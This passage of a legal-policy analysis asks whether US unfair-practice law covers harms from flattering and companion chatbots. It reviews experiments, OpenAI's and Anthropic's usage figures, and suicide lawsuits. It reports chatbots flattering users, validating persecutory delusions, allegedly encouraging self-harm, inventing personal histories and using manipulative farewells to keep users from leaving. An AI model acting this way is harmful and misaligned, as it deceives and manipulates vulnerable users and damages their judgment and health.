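No AI case has settled these questions. *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (TechFreedom, 2026), a letter from a technology policy group, counted thirteen AI consumer protection cases on the FTC's website in March 2026 and found none that appeared to have reached a decision on the merits. The group's earlier *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (TechFreedom, 2022) argued that the agency should pursue subjective harms case by case, because rules on them would risk exceeding its constitutional role. It urged caution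 even with informal guidance, since the agency had very rarely litigated such harms.

### Sorting the alleged harms

Death and self-harm fit the test best, because the 1980 letter recognises "unwarranted health and safety risks" as a ground for unfairness. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) reports on Kentucky's complaint against Character.AI, parts of which became public only in October 2026. The complaint alleges that chatbots encouraged users to starve and injure themselves. Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour after the company added safety measures, but those measures do not undo earlier injuries. Medical records and time-stamped chats would make this harm tangible, and the parties would then dispute its cause.

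A psychiatric crisis is also a health injury if it amounts to illness. A diagnosis, a hospital admission or weeks off work would distinguish it from ordinary distress. The company will often reply that the user was already unwell, so a regulator would want records from before the heavy use began.

Lost money is the most conventional injury, but someone who pays for a companion chatbot and enjoys it has received what they bought. A purchase made under pressure is better evidence of injury, as in an older case where servicemen dismantled customers' furnaces and refused to reassemble them until the customers bought parts or services. Billing records could show how many people paid within minutes of an emotional appeal and how many soon asked for refunds.

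Courts have counted lost time as injury, but mostly when victims spent it repairing damage. Hours of conversation with a chatbot differ because the user may have wanted them. Time spent after the user has tried to leave is a stronger candidate, especially if it led to missed shifts or a failed course.

When flattering advice leads to a bad decision, how tangible the injury is depends on the results. If a chatbot praises a hopeless business plan and the user loses $40,000 in savings on it, the injury is financial. If it applauds someone for stopping their medication and they relapse, the injury is medical. Praise that leads to no decision causes no injury in the legal sense. A regulator would have to show that the flattery affected the decision, which is difficult because people have many reasons for what they do.

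Lost relationships are harder to classify as substantial injury. The FTC alleged "social harm" in the SpyFone complaint, but alongside physical and financial harm. An estrangement becomes more tangible if someone loses their home or childcare, or has to pay for a divorce. Without such consequences, a court would probably treat the harm as subjective, however much it matters to the people involved.

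Distress without other harm fits the definition of substantial injury least well. Examples are guilt after a chatbot's plea, embarrassment at having believed its praise, and grief when a company retires a model. If the distress becomes severe enough to need treatment, it belongs with the health injuries. Otherwise, the 1980 rule probably excludes it, even if the company caused it deliberately.

### Grave harm to a few or small harm to many

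Suppose a companion app has two million users and one of its features leads twenty of them to attempt suicide. The rate is one in 100,000, but the injury is substantial because each case is grave. The tractors in *International Harvester* injured people at a similar rate.

If the app's pleas lead one million users to buy a five-dollar upgrade they did not want, each loses little, but together they lose $5 million. This second route requires each person to have lost something. If a manipulative farewell keeps people for an extra 80 seconds, about as long as in the experiment described earlier, ten million such farewells a day take up more than 220,000 hours. Those hours are not an injury if the users did not mind staying.

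### Harm that is only likely

A regulator can act before suicide attempts occur if the feature is "likely to cause" them. In *LabMD*, the FTC interpreted this phrase to cover a significant risk, so a practice could be unfair if the possible injury was large, "even if likelihood of the injury occurring is low". The Eleventh Circuit disagreed in 2016, writing that it did not read "likely" to include something with a low likelihood.

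This disagreement matters most for rare tragedies. In the first example, any one user's risk is tiny, but someone among the two million will almost certainly be hurt. The FTC could argue that the relevant probability is that of at least one user being hurt, since the statute refers to "consumers" in the plural. That argument is reasonable but untested, and it requires a reliable estimate of the injury rate. Where injuries have already happened, a regulator would do better to plead that the practice "causes" them.

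### Harm through other people's acts

A chatbot usually causes harm through what someone does after talking to it, so its maker can blame that person. Two appeals courts have rejected similar defences.

In *FTC v. Neovi, Inc* (McKeown, 2010), the company ran Qchex, a website that created and sent cheques for users without properly checking that the bank accounts were theirs. Over six years it froze more than 13,750 accounts for fraud, and cheques from those accounts made up more than half the total value drawn. The company argued that only users could create cheques, because nothing happened "without user input". McKeown replied that, by this logic, a publishing house would not create books, since authors supply the content. A company is liable if its conduct contributes to an injury that is a "predictable consequence", even if someone else would have harmed the same people anyway.

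A chatbot company could make the Qchex argument almost word for word, since its model normally produces nothing until a user types. *Neovi* is a strong answer to that argument. The court also counted the "time, trouble, aggravation, and money" that victims spent getting reimbursed as part of the injury, although these harms followed from a financial loss.

*Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp* (Ambro, 2015) concerned a hotel company whose weak security allegedly let hackers take the card details of more than 619,000 customers, leading to at least $10.6 million in fraud. Wyndham argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when it is the victim of criminals. Ambro held that a company generally remains liable for foreseeable harm even if someone else caused it more directly. Hackers had attacked Wyndham three times, and Ambro thought it especially implausible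 to call the second and third attacks unforeseeable. The court was deciding only whether the case could proceed, so it took the FTC's allegations as true.

OpenAI's position may have changed similarly in April 2025, when users posted examples of ChatGPT encouraging dangerous decisions. Harm that followed the same kind of flattery is easier to call foreseeable if it occurred after that date.

Both precedents are weaker where the injured person is also the one who acted. The fraudsters who used Qchex and the hackers who breached Wyndham harmed other people, whereas a user who leaves a marriage on a chatbot's advice has made a personal choice, and a court may be reluctant to attribute it to the company. Florida's suit against OpenAI is closer to the two precedents. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the state accuses the company of spurring young people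 to commit crimes and acts of violence, whose victims may never have used ChatGPT.

The evidence would also be harder to gather than it was in *Neovi*. Nobody could say exactly how many of the cheques were fraudulent, but the frozen accounts gave the court a usable measure. Chat logs contain no comparable evidence that flattery caused a breakdown, and among hundreds of millions of users, some will have a crisis regardless of what the chatbot does. A regulator would therefore need to compare people who encountered the practice with similar people who did not.

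## What studies and company records show about harm to users

Randomised experiments are the best way to compare people who use a flattering chatbot with people who use a neutral one. Chance decides who gets which chatbot, so the two groups start out alike on average, and the chatbot's design is the most likely cause of any later difference. A survey that follows users over time is weaker evidence, because lonely people may choose to use chatbots more. A count of users in distress is weaker still if it has no comparison group, and a newly filed lawsuit gives one side's account of what happened to one person.

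Experiments are the strongest method researchers have used, but they cannot ethically test whether a chatbot drives people to suicide. Their experiments have so far covered the mildest harms, measuring outcomes such as willingness to apologise or sadness when a conversation ends. The evidence on deaths and breakdowns comes from company statistics and court filings, where it is hardest to rule out the user's earlier state as the cause.

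### Flattering advice in a single conversation

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how one flattering reply or conversation affects a person's judgment. They first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often. The models also took the writer's side in 51 per cent of 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

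Three experiments with 2,405 people followed. In two, people imagined being in a dispute taken from the forum and read one reply, which either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. The table shows the difference between the flattered group and the other group on seven-point scales, with the percentage change in brackets.

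| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply credited to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic setting, where flattery reduced willingness to repair the relationship by about half a point. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of people who had received a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had been flattered.

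People rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the live chat, they also trusted the flattering model more and were 13 per cent more willing to return to it. A warm tone did not change how right people thought they were, which supports the distinction drawn earlier between a chatbot's manner and the substance of its answers. Telling people that a human wrote the reply did not change that judgment either.

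The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral group. Cheng and colleagues compared a model that endorsed users' actions with one that disapproved of them, partly because people often read supposedly neutral replies as approval. The difference between the groups therefore combines the effects of flattery and criticism. A company could accept the results in the table and still argue that it has no duty to criticize its customers. The experiments also recorded intentions after one sitting, so they cannot show whether anyone's relationships suffered. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reported two of the three experiments, and the third, added for the journal version, found the same pattern.

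Later work suggests that the choice of comparison model matters. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 1,099 people discuss a conflict with either a flattering or a neutral model. After one conversation, the flattered group was no more inclined to blame the other person and no worse at taking that person's perspective. This result and that of Cheng and colleagues can both be true, because blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right. But some of the difference that Cheng and colleagues measured may have come from the disapproving model's criticism.

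### Three weeks of flattery

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a longer trial with 1,364 American adults between January and April 2026. They randomly assigned people to a flattering model, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. The three chatbots were the same version of GPT-4o with different instructions, and a second step removed any remaining validation from the neutral model's replies. People in the chatbot groups had twelve conversations about questionable personal decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

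After three weeks, the flattered group was slightly less satisfied with its real-world social life than the neutral group, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each group, the person from the neutral group would be more satisfied about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. The flattered group was also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family, and reported stronger intentions to act on the chatbot's advice.

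Several expected harms did not appear. Flattered participants spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did. They were no less intellectually humble, felt no less understood by other people, and had no worse emotional well-being. The small effects that did appear were not concentrated among people with weak social ties or agreeable personalities, which makes it harder to attribute them to a vulnerable minority.

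The trial is better evidence than the *Science* experiments that flattery itself has a lasting effect, because it had a neutral group and ran for weeks. But the drop in satisfaction was an exploratory result, not a main outcome, and the chatbots forgot each conversation once it ended, unlike commercial products with memory. A drop of a fifth of a point on a satisfaction scale looks like the subjective harm that the FTC's 1980 letter ordinarily excludes, although Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects can add up across hundreds of millions of users.

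### Trials of attachment and dependence

The farewell experiments described earlier measured minutes of extra use, but dependence takes longer to develop. The most careful trial of dependence is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The researchers varied how strongly a chatbot's replies encouraged friendship with the user.

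They did this by changing the model's internal calculations instead of its instructions. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a "steering vector", a direction in those numbers that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour such as simulated emotion, personal disclosure and claims of lived experience. They then added or subtracted that direction as the model wrote. A setting of +1 produced the warmest version, −1 produced the coldest, and 0 left the model unchanged. This method let the researchers vary warmth by set amounts, and participants could not easily override the setting by asking the model to behave differently.

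In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. People who had a relationship-seeking version scored about 6 points higher out of 100 than people who had a relationship-avoiding one, both on sadness when conversations ended and on wanting AI companionship in future. Yet they enjoyed the chatbot less as time went on. The relationship-seeking versions began with an 11-point lead in how engaging people found them, which shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session.

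Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", a pattern known from addiction research. They classed 23 per cent of participants as showing signs of it because their attachment grew while their enjoyment fell. They estimate that one more person would show the pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, an increase of about four percentage points. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, the estimate was one in every 11.

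Users became most attached at a moderate warmth setting of +0.5, and the warmest version put people off. The researchers scored 100 commercial and open models on the same scale and placed the typical 2025 model at about +0.28. If that is right, ordinary chatbots were already closer to the setting that produced the most attachment than to the coldest one.

In the trial, relationship-seeking made no difference to a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being, with a margin of error of only 0.05 standard deviations either way. It also had no clear effect on loneliness and social connection. People assigned to discuss emotional subjects ended the month in slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than people assigned to discuss politics. The researchers think this may reflect a missed benefit more than direct harm.

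A defendant would point out that the comparison group used a chatbot made deliberately cold, so the main differences between the groups do not show that an ordinary assistant is worse than a neutral one. The researchers also asked participants to talk to the chatbot every weekday, so the study cannot show whether they would have found it hard to stop.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. The trial was part of a larger project on emotional uses of ChatGPT. Phang and colleagues describe that project in a companion paper, which also supplied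 the tools for detecting emotional content in the trial's conversations.

The trial's most quoted result is that people who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent and less sociable. This is only a correlation, because the researchers assigned the voice and the topic but participants chose how long to talk. Their daily averages ranged from one minute to nearly 28. People who were becoming lonelier may have talked longer as a result. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show how people would have changed over the month without one.

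In the randomised comparisons, by contrast, people given the engaging voice were slightly less dependent than people given plain text, by 0.11 on a five-point scale, and slightly less lonely, after adjusting for time spent. People assigned personal topics were a little lonelier than those given open-ended ones but less dependent. Dependence was low to begin with, averaging 1.45 out of 5 after the first week. Fang and colleagues concluded that a more human-like design does not necessarily make users worse off. A regulator would note that OpenAI staff co-wrote the study, though its findings on heavy use were unfavourable to the company.

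A smaller trial also complicates the idea that companion chatbots are inherently addictive. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), researchers assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for three weeks. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This does not show that companion chatbots are harmless, but a company could use it to argue that habitual use does not prove manipulation.

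The longest study followed people for about a year but had no random assignment. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and later surveyed 439 of them again. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other human beings. A year is long enough for dependence to form, but 63 per cent of the original group dropped out. The researchers applied a statistical correction for the dropouts, but it cannot show whether chatbot use came before the loss of human contact, since people whose friendships are failing may turn to a companion chatbot.

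### What OpenAI's figures count

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious trouble, but only as percentages of weekly users. The Australian Psychological Society converted two of these percentages into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users, and the same arithmetic gives the third.

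| Sign detected in a given week | Share of users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Adding the rows would overstate the total, because some users fall into more than one group. OpenAI also compares its detection method to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company called the figures initial estimates that could change substantially.

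OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week does not measure how many people the chatbot harmed. If 0.14 per cent would have shown those signs without ChatGPT's influence, the chatbot would have made the other 0.01 per cent, or 80,000 people, suicidal. If the underlying rate were 0.15 per cent, it would have caused no net harm, and if the rate were 0.16 per cent, it would have protected more people than it hurt. The estimate is consistent with all three possibilities. People also bring their distress to a chatbot because it is available at night and does not judge them, so a high count may partly reflect where they go for help.

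The figures could still help a regulator argue that harm was foreseeable, because they show that by October 2025 OpenAI knew that large numbers of vulnerable people were using its product. OpenAI published them with evidence that design affects how the chatbot treats such people. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the updated GPT-5 met OpenAI's standard 97 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the version released in August. For conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, the rate rose from 27 to 92 per cent. These improvements make it hard to argue that nothing could be done, although OpenAI set the standard, chose the conversations and used automated graders, and better answers may not mean fewer injuries.

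### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's general assistant, from one week in December 2025. Its two lead authors work at Anthropic. In the study, a person counts as "disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. An AI classifier rated each relevant conversation for its potential to disempower the user. Its ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time.

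Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. The combined rate for moderate and severe cases of every kind was about 8 per cent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent in those about software development.

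Among conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, well ahead of invented facts. In some, Claude replied "CONFIRMED" to users who believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Users usually asked for the validation and built on it, so the false belief grew over the conversation. This makes it hard to separate the design's contribution from the user's.

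The researchers also looked for signs that harm had happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, or about one in 2,100, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some of them had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In 0.018 per cent, or about one in 5,600, users had taken an action they seemed to regret, such as sending a partner a message that Claude had drafted. The phrase "it wasn't me" recurred in these conversations. Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably minimums, because many people who regret a decision never go back and tell the chatbot.

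This is the closest any of the large studies comes to the tangible consequences that the injury test requires. But the researchers saw only single conversations, without medical records or follow-up, and had no comparison group. Potentially disempowering conversations became more common in the user feedback over 2025, though the researchers decline to attribute the increase to any version of Claude. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trains on such ratings risks rewarding the behaviour, much as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

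### The lawsuits over deaths and breakdowns

The most serious alleged harms are the subject of lawsuits. In the leading case, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. Raine, a 16-year-old from California, had died by suicide that spring. His parents allege that ChatGPT became his suicide coach and systematically isolated him from the people close to him when he raised mental health problems, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

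Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing that a full reading of the chats shows Raine's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and OpenAI (2025) later said the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

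Both of OpenAI's points could be true without settling the case. A history of suicidal thoughts makes it harder to prove that the chatbot caused the death, but the chatbot could still have made a dangerous condition worse. The 100 referrals may show that the safeguards worked, but a plaintiff could reply that they show the system repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation.

Later suits involve users with and without a history of mental illness. In seven suits filed in November 2025, plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for suicides and delusions, even among users who they say had no such history (Fortune, 2025). If they can prove that, prior illness becomes a weaker explanation for the harm, although people with no history of mental illness do sometimes fall ill without using a chatbot. A Californian who sued in July 2026 says he already had bipolar disorder. Law360's *Calif. Man Says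 ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports his allegation that he told ChatGPT about his delusions and that it drove him deeper into them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. His illness complicates proving that ChatGPT caused the harm, but if the chats show that he disclosed it, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

Other claims concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. A suit filed in December 2025, which also names Microsoft, was the first to tie a chatbot to a homicide, according to Fortune (2025). Soelberg's own estate has a separate federal case, which alleges that conversations with ChatGPT fed his delusions. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to stop that case because of the parallel state litigation, The Answer San Diego reported in *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming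 ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge ruled on the overlap between the lawsuits, not on what caused the deaths.

Most of the state cases are now grouped in San Francisco. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported that a judge coordinated 13 of them, including Raine's, at the end of January 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, from a group that represents plaintiffs, describes them as arising from GPT-4o, the model whose sycophancy OpenAI admitted in the spring of 2025. If a user's decline coincided with the GPT-4o update, the plaintiffs will have a better argument about design than heavy use alone would give them.

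The coordinated cases are still at an early stage. In August 2026 the judge now in charge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix counted five new private complaints in one week of October, and Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three of that month's suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have found that ChatGPT caused a user's death or breakdown.

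### How far the evidence goes for each harm

Randomised experiments provide strong evidence that flattery changes people's judgment. The evidence that it injures them in the legal sense is much weaker, because these experiments did not link flattery to any harmful decision. The Claude study suggests that such decisions do happen, though rarely, but it cannot show what those users would have done without the chatbot.

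The evidence on dependence supports a narrower claim than critics usually make. A chatbot built to seek a relationship makes people more attached to it and more eager for such company in future, even as they enjoy it less. No trial has yet shown that this attachment becomes hard to reduce or damages the rest of a person's life, and the definition of emotional dependence includes both. Surveys of heavy users are consistent with such damage, but they are equally consistent with unhappy people seeking comfort.

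Nobody disputes that death and psychosis are substantial injuries, but the evidence that chatbot design causes them consists of individual histories, allegations and counts without a comparison group. The reassuring trials are too small to detect such rare events. OpenAI estimates that 0.07 per cent of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At that rate, a trial of 2,028 people would include one or two such users, too few to reveal whether a warmer chatbot had made these episodes more common. For now, a regulator's best evidence that the design contributed would be the chats of people who became ill, read alongside their medical records and the dates on which the model changed.

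## Whether adult users can reasonably avoid the harm

An unfairness claim fails if users could reasonably have avoided the injury, even if a regulator proves that the chatbot's design caused it. This condition reflects a general trust that bad products lose business because dissatisfied customers go elsewhere. The FTC wrote in 1980 that it does not bring unfairness cases "to second-guess the wisdom of particular consumer decisions". An adult who knows that a companion chatbot always agrees, and likes it that way, has made a choice the agency would normally respect.

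The word "reasonably" limits that trust. A footnote to the 1980 letter notes that people could avoid almost any injury by hiring experts to test every product in advance, but few can afford to. The letter also says that sellers can stop buyers from protecting themselves by withholding information they need, coercing them, or exerting undue influence over people who are easily swayed.

### Before and after the injury

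Customers can avoid an injury by anticipating it or by limiting the damage once it has begun. Clark (1988) considered both possibilities in *Orkin Exterminating Company Inc v. Federal Trade Commission*, in which the pest-control company challenged the FTC's order over its increased fees. Nothing in the contracts suggested that the fee could rise with inflation, so customers had no reason to look elsewhere before signing.

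Orkin later cancelled the increase for about 21,500 customers, but it told people about this relief only if they complained. Some competitors offered to take over the contracts at the old price, though their own standard contracts allowed later increases. Customers who switched also had to find another reliable company and complete a new agreement. More than 42,000 customers cancelled, for reasons the record does not show, but Clark still upheld the finding that customers could not reasonably have avoided the injury. So evidence that many people have quit a chatbot would not by itself defeat an unfairness claim.

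The tractor case, *International Harvester*, clarifies what it means to anticipate an injury. From 1963, manuals for new tractors told drivers not to open a hot fuel cap, and following that advice would have prevented every accident. But one farmer testified, "Not in my wildest imagination had I thought that could happen." According to the opinion in the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Decisions* (1984), whether people can avoid an injury depends on whether they know the steps to take and also "whether they understand the necessity" of taking them.

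In the Qchex case, the company argued that fraud victims could have limited their losses by contacting their banks. McKeown disagreed. Some victims probably never noticed the withdrawals, and those who noticed them lost the use of their money until the bank returned it. The company was also uncooperative with people who tried to get their money back. An injury is therefore not necessarily reasonably avoidable just because victims have a remedy.

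The best precedent for a chatbot company is *Gary Davis v. Hsbc Bank Nevada, N.A* (Nelson, 2012), a private suit claiming that HSBC and the retailer Best Buy had not adequately disclosed a credit card's annual fee. The advertisement said only that "other restrictions may apply", but the fee was in the terms that Davis accepted without reading. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, the court reasoned that Davis could have abandoned the application or closed the account within 90 days, so any harm was "the product of his own behavior, not the advertisements".

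The law professor Tushnet (2012) objected to part of this reasoning. "Other restrictions" sounds like a warning that the bank may reject some applicants, so it would not prompt most people to look for a fee. A notice that a chatbot "can make mistakes" has a similar weakness, because it suggests random errors, whereas flattery is a consistent error in the user's favour.

Courts sometimes decide unfairness cases without a trial, as they did in Orkin and Qchex. In January 2026, the Eleventh Circuit upheld another such judgment, against a corporate payments company, citing "overwhelming" evidence of unfair and deceptive practices, according to Orrick's *Eleventh Circuit rules in favor of FTC against ‘deceptive’ company* (2026). A chatbot case is less likely to be decided without a trial because users would differ in what they knew and how easily they could have left, whereas Orkin's customers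 all had much the same contract.

### The company's case

A company could argue that its users are in Davis's position. Nobody has to use a chatbot, deleting an app takes a moment, and there are plenty of rivals. Six of the sixteen people whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed had ended their relationships with their chatbots, and another had used three different companion apps. Companies also publish warnings, such as Character.AI's statement to users that its characters are not real people. After OpenAI's public admission about GPT-4o in 2025 and the press coverage that followed, many adults will have heard that chatbots flatter.

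Some users understand that their chatbot will take their side. One woman in the study said that if she described a problem with her boyfriend, her companion chatbot would tell her that she was right and he was wrong. "I guess it felt good to have someone validate my feelings," she said. She went back to the chatbot more often because she could count on it to agree.

The FTC's present leadership would be reluctant to override such a choice. Mufarrige said in 2025 that individuals and families understand which products are best for them, and that government does not. People can also choose sensibly without knowing everything. His example was a car's suspension, which most drivers could not describe and don't need to. But he added that concealing a flaw harms buyers who would have chosen a different car had they known about it. A regulator would have to show that flattery is that kind of flaw,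 and that the user did not already know about it.

### Why users may not see the risk

Users can notice an unexpected fee when it eventually appears on a bill, but successful flattery is harder to notice because it feels like good advice. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated the flattering replies as higher in quality. Someone who is pleased with an answer has little reason to check it or try another chatbot, so competition may not correct the problem. Competition could even make the problem worse if companies win customers by being more agreeable than their rivals.

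The tractor case offers a close parallel. Excess pressure in the tank could make the engine sputter or stall, as if it were running out of fuel. A driver who noticed this might open the cap to check the level, which was the one thing that could cause the accident. Similarly, a person with doubts about a decision may ask a chatbot for a second opinion. If the chatbot flatters them, they have exposed themselves to the harm by acting on a doubt that might have protected them.

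The tractor company's own engineers commonly removed the caps during tests, which suggests that the danger was not obvious even to experts. Similarly, ordinary users can hardly be expected to foresee the flattery that OpenAI's own launch tests missed in April 2025. OpenAI's best reply is that users spotted the flattery within days of the update and posted examples. But those examples were absurd, like the praise for the soggy cereal cafe. Flattery is harder to recognise when a chatbot takes one side of a family quarrel, especially for the person it agrees with.

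A chatbot can also change after someone has chosen it. A person who picked ChatGPT in early 2025 for its frank advice would have been using a more flattering chatbot by late April without making any new decision. OpenAI had presented the update as an improvement to the model's personality. Orkin's customers also faced a change they had no reason to expect, but Orkin had broken a contract, whereas chatbot companies usually reserve the right to alter their service. Mufarrige thinks enforcers should look for firms that exploit customers' reasonable expectations where a contract is ambiguous or doesn't address the issue. A company that made its chatbot markedly more flattering without saying so would be a plausible target under that approach.

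The change may also come from a single character. The woman whose Character.AI companion threatened suicide had not read the book the character was based on, and at first he seemed like a gentleman. Later he called her an idiot and told her to change her dress before a party, according to Chen and Hiniker. She could not have known at the start what the relationship would become. She did eventually leave, so her case is better evidence that users cannot foresee the harm than that they cannot escape it.

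### Replika and the cost of leaving

Events in February 2023 showed how painful it can be to leave a chatbot. Replika's owner, Luka, blocked the erotic role-play it had offered to paying users. At about the same time, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Companions that had been affectionate for months began to change the subject. Users described them as cold or unrecognisable, and moderators of the main Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention services.

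In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues found that the update led customers to feel that their companion's identity had been lost. That feeling predicted mourning and a lower opinion of the "new" companion than of the original. A subscriber who disliked the change could keep paying for a companion that no longer seemed the same, or cancel and lose it. They could buy a similar product from another company, but it would not be the companion they had known.

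Orkin's customers faced the inconvenience of finding another pest-control company, but a Replika user who left also gave up a relationship that had taken months to build. In late March 2023, Luka offered the earlier version back to people who had joined before 1 February. The offer was more generous than Orkin's programme because users did not have to complain to qualify. But they had waited about seven weeks for it, and under McKeown's reasoning in the Qchex case, a later repair does not undo earlier losses.

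Grief over a changed chatbot is probably not a substantial injury on its own, but it can still matter to whether users can reasonably avoid other harm. If a chatbot's flattery is costing someone money or damaging their health, they may stay because they are attached to it. The regulator would prove the financial or medical injury under the first condition and use the attachment to explain why the person could not reasonably avoid it.

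However, people are attached to many things they buy, and affection for a good product is not an obstacle the seller "unreasonably" created. An autistic man in Chen and Hiniker's study was comforted when his companion on the app Kindroid claimed to be autistic too and to have been disliked by its own family for it. He thought the $40 he paid was worth it. But he also wanted to leave Kindroid and could not keep to his decision, because the companions' moving faces and waving hands made them seem so alive.

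His judgment that the app was good value deserves respect, but it rested partly on a life story the chatbot had invented. His failure to leave is weaker evidence of unfairness than it first appears, because he attributed it to realistic animation, which many customers want. A woman who decided to delete Replika after an exam said her companion's farewell made her "second-guess everything". When she logged in again several years later, it told her it had missed her. A plea made as the customer is leaving is a more convincing example of an unreasonable obstacle than general likeability, because it interferes directly with the decision to leave and the customer doesn't need it.

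The Replika change also gives companies an argument against abrupt regulation. Users were distressed after their chatbots became less intimate, and a regulator that forced a company to suddenly make its chatbot less warm could cause the same kind of loss. The difficulty of leaving is therefore a reason to intervene before people become attached, and to give existing users time to adjust.

### Whether disclosure solves the problem

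If users do not know about a risk, the simplest remedy is to tell them. Companion chatbots in New York must regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human. OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025 and controls for its warmth and enthusiasm that December. A company could cite these measures as evidence that its users can protect themselves.

Reminding users that they are talking to a machine may not help them avoid the harm. Cheng and colleagues found that knowing the adviser was a machine did not protect people from its flattery.

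Users of companion chatbots often already know that they are talking to a machine. When a woman in the study by Chen and Hiniker was travelling alone, her companion recommended a nearby restaurant and claimed to have eaten there on a business trip. She "truly felt" that she was no longer lonely even though she knew the story was invented, so she would have learned nothing from a reminder that her companion was a machine.

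Such reminders resemble the decal that the tractor company introduced in 1976, which told drivers to tighten the fuel cap but did not explain what could happen if they opened it. An adequate warning about a chatbot would have to describe the danger. It might say that the model tends to agree with users even when they are wrong, and that users should consult someone else before acting on its advice about money, medication or family. This could help a person who wants an honest opinion on a contract, but it would help less if someone already knows that the chatbot flatters and feels unable to stop using it.

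None of the trials described earlier tested break prompts, so any estimate of their effect is indirect. In the experiments, a single flattering reply was enough to change people's judgment, and manipulative farewells worked after a five-minute conversation, so a prompt that appears after an hour or more would come too late to prevent either effect. Break prompts might reduce the time people spend with a chatbot, but that would relieve loneliness only if heavy use causes it, which the trial by Fang and colleagues could not establish.

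Personality settings could in principle do more, because they change the product itself. But the available controls may change the chatbot's tone without reducing its flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery was no less persuasive in a machine-like tone than in a warm one, so a user who turned down the warmth could still receive the same bad advice.

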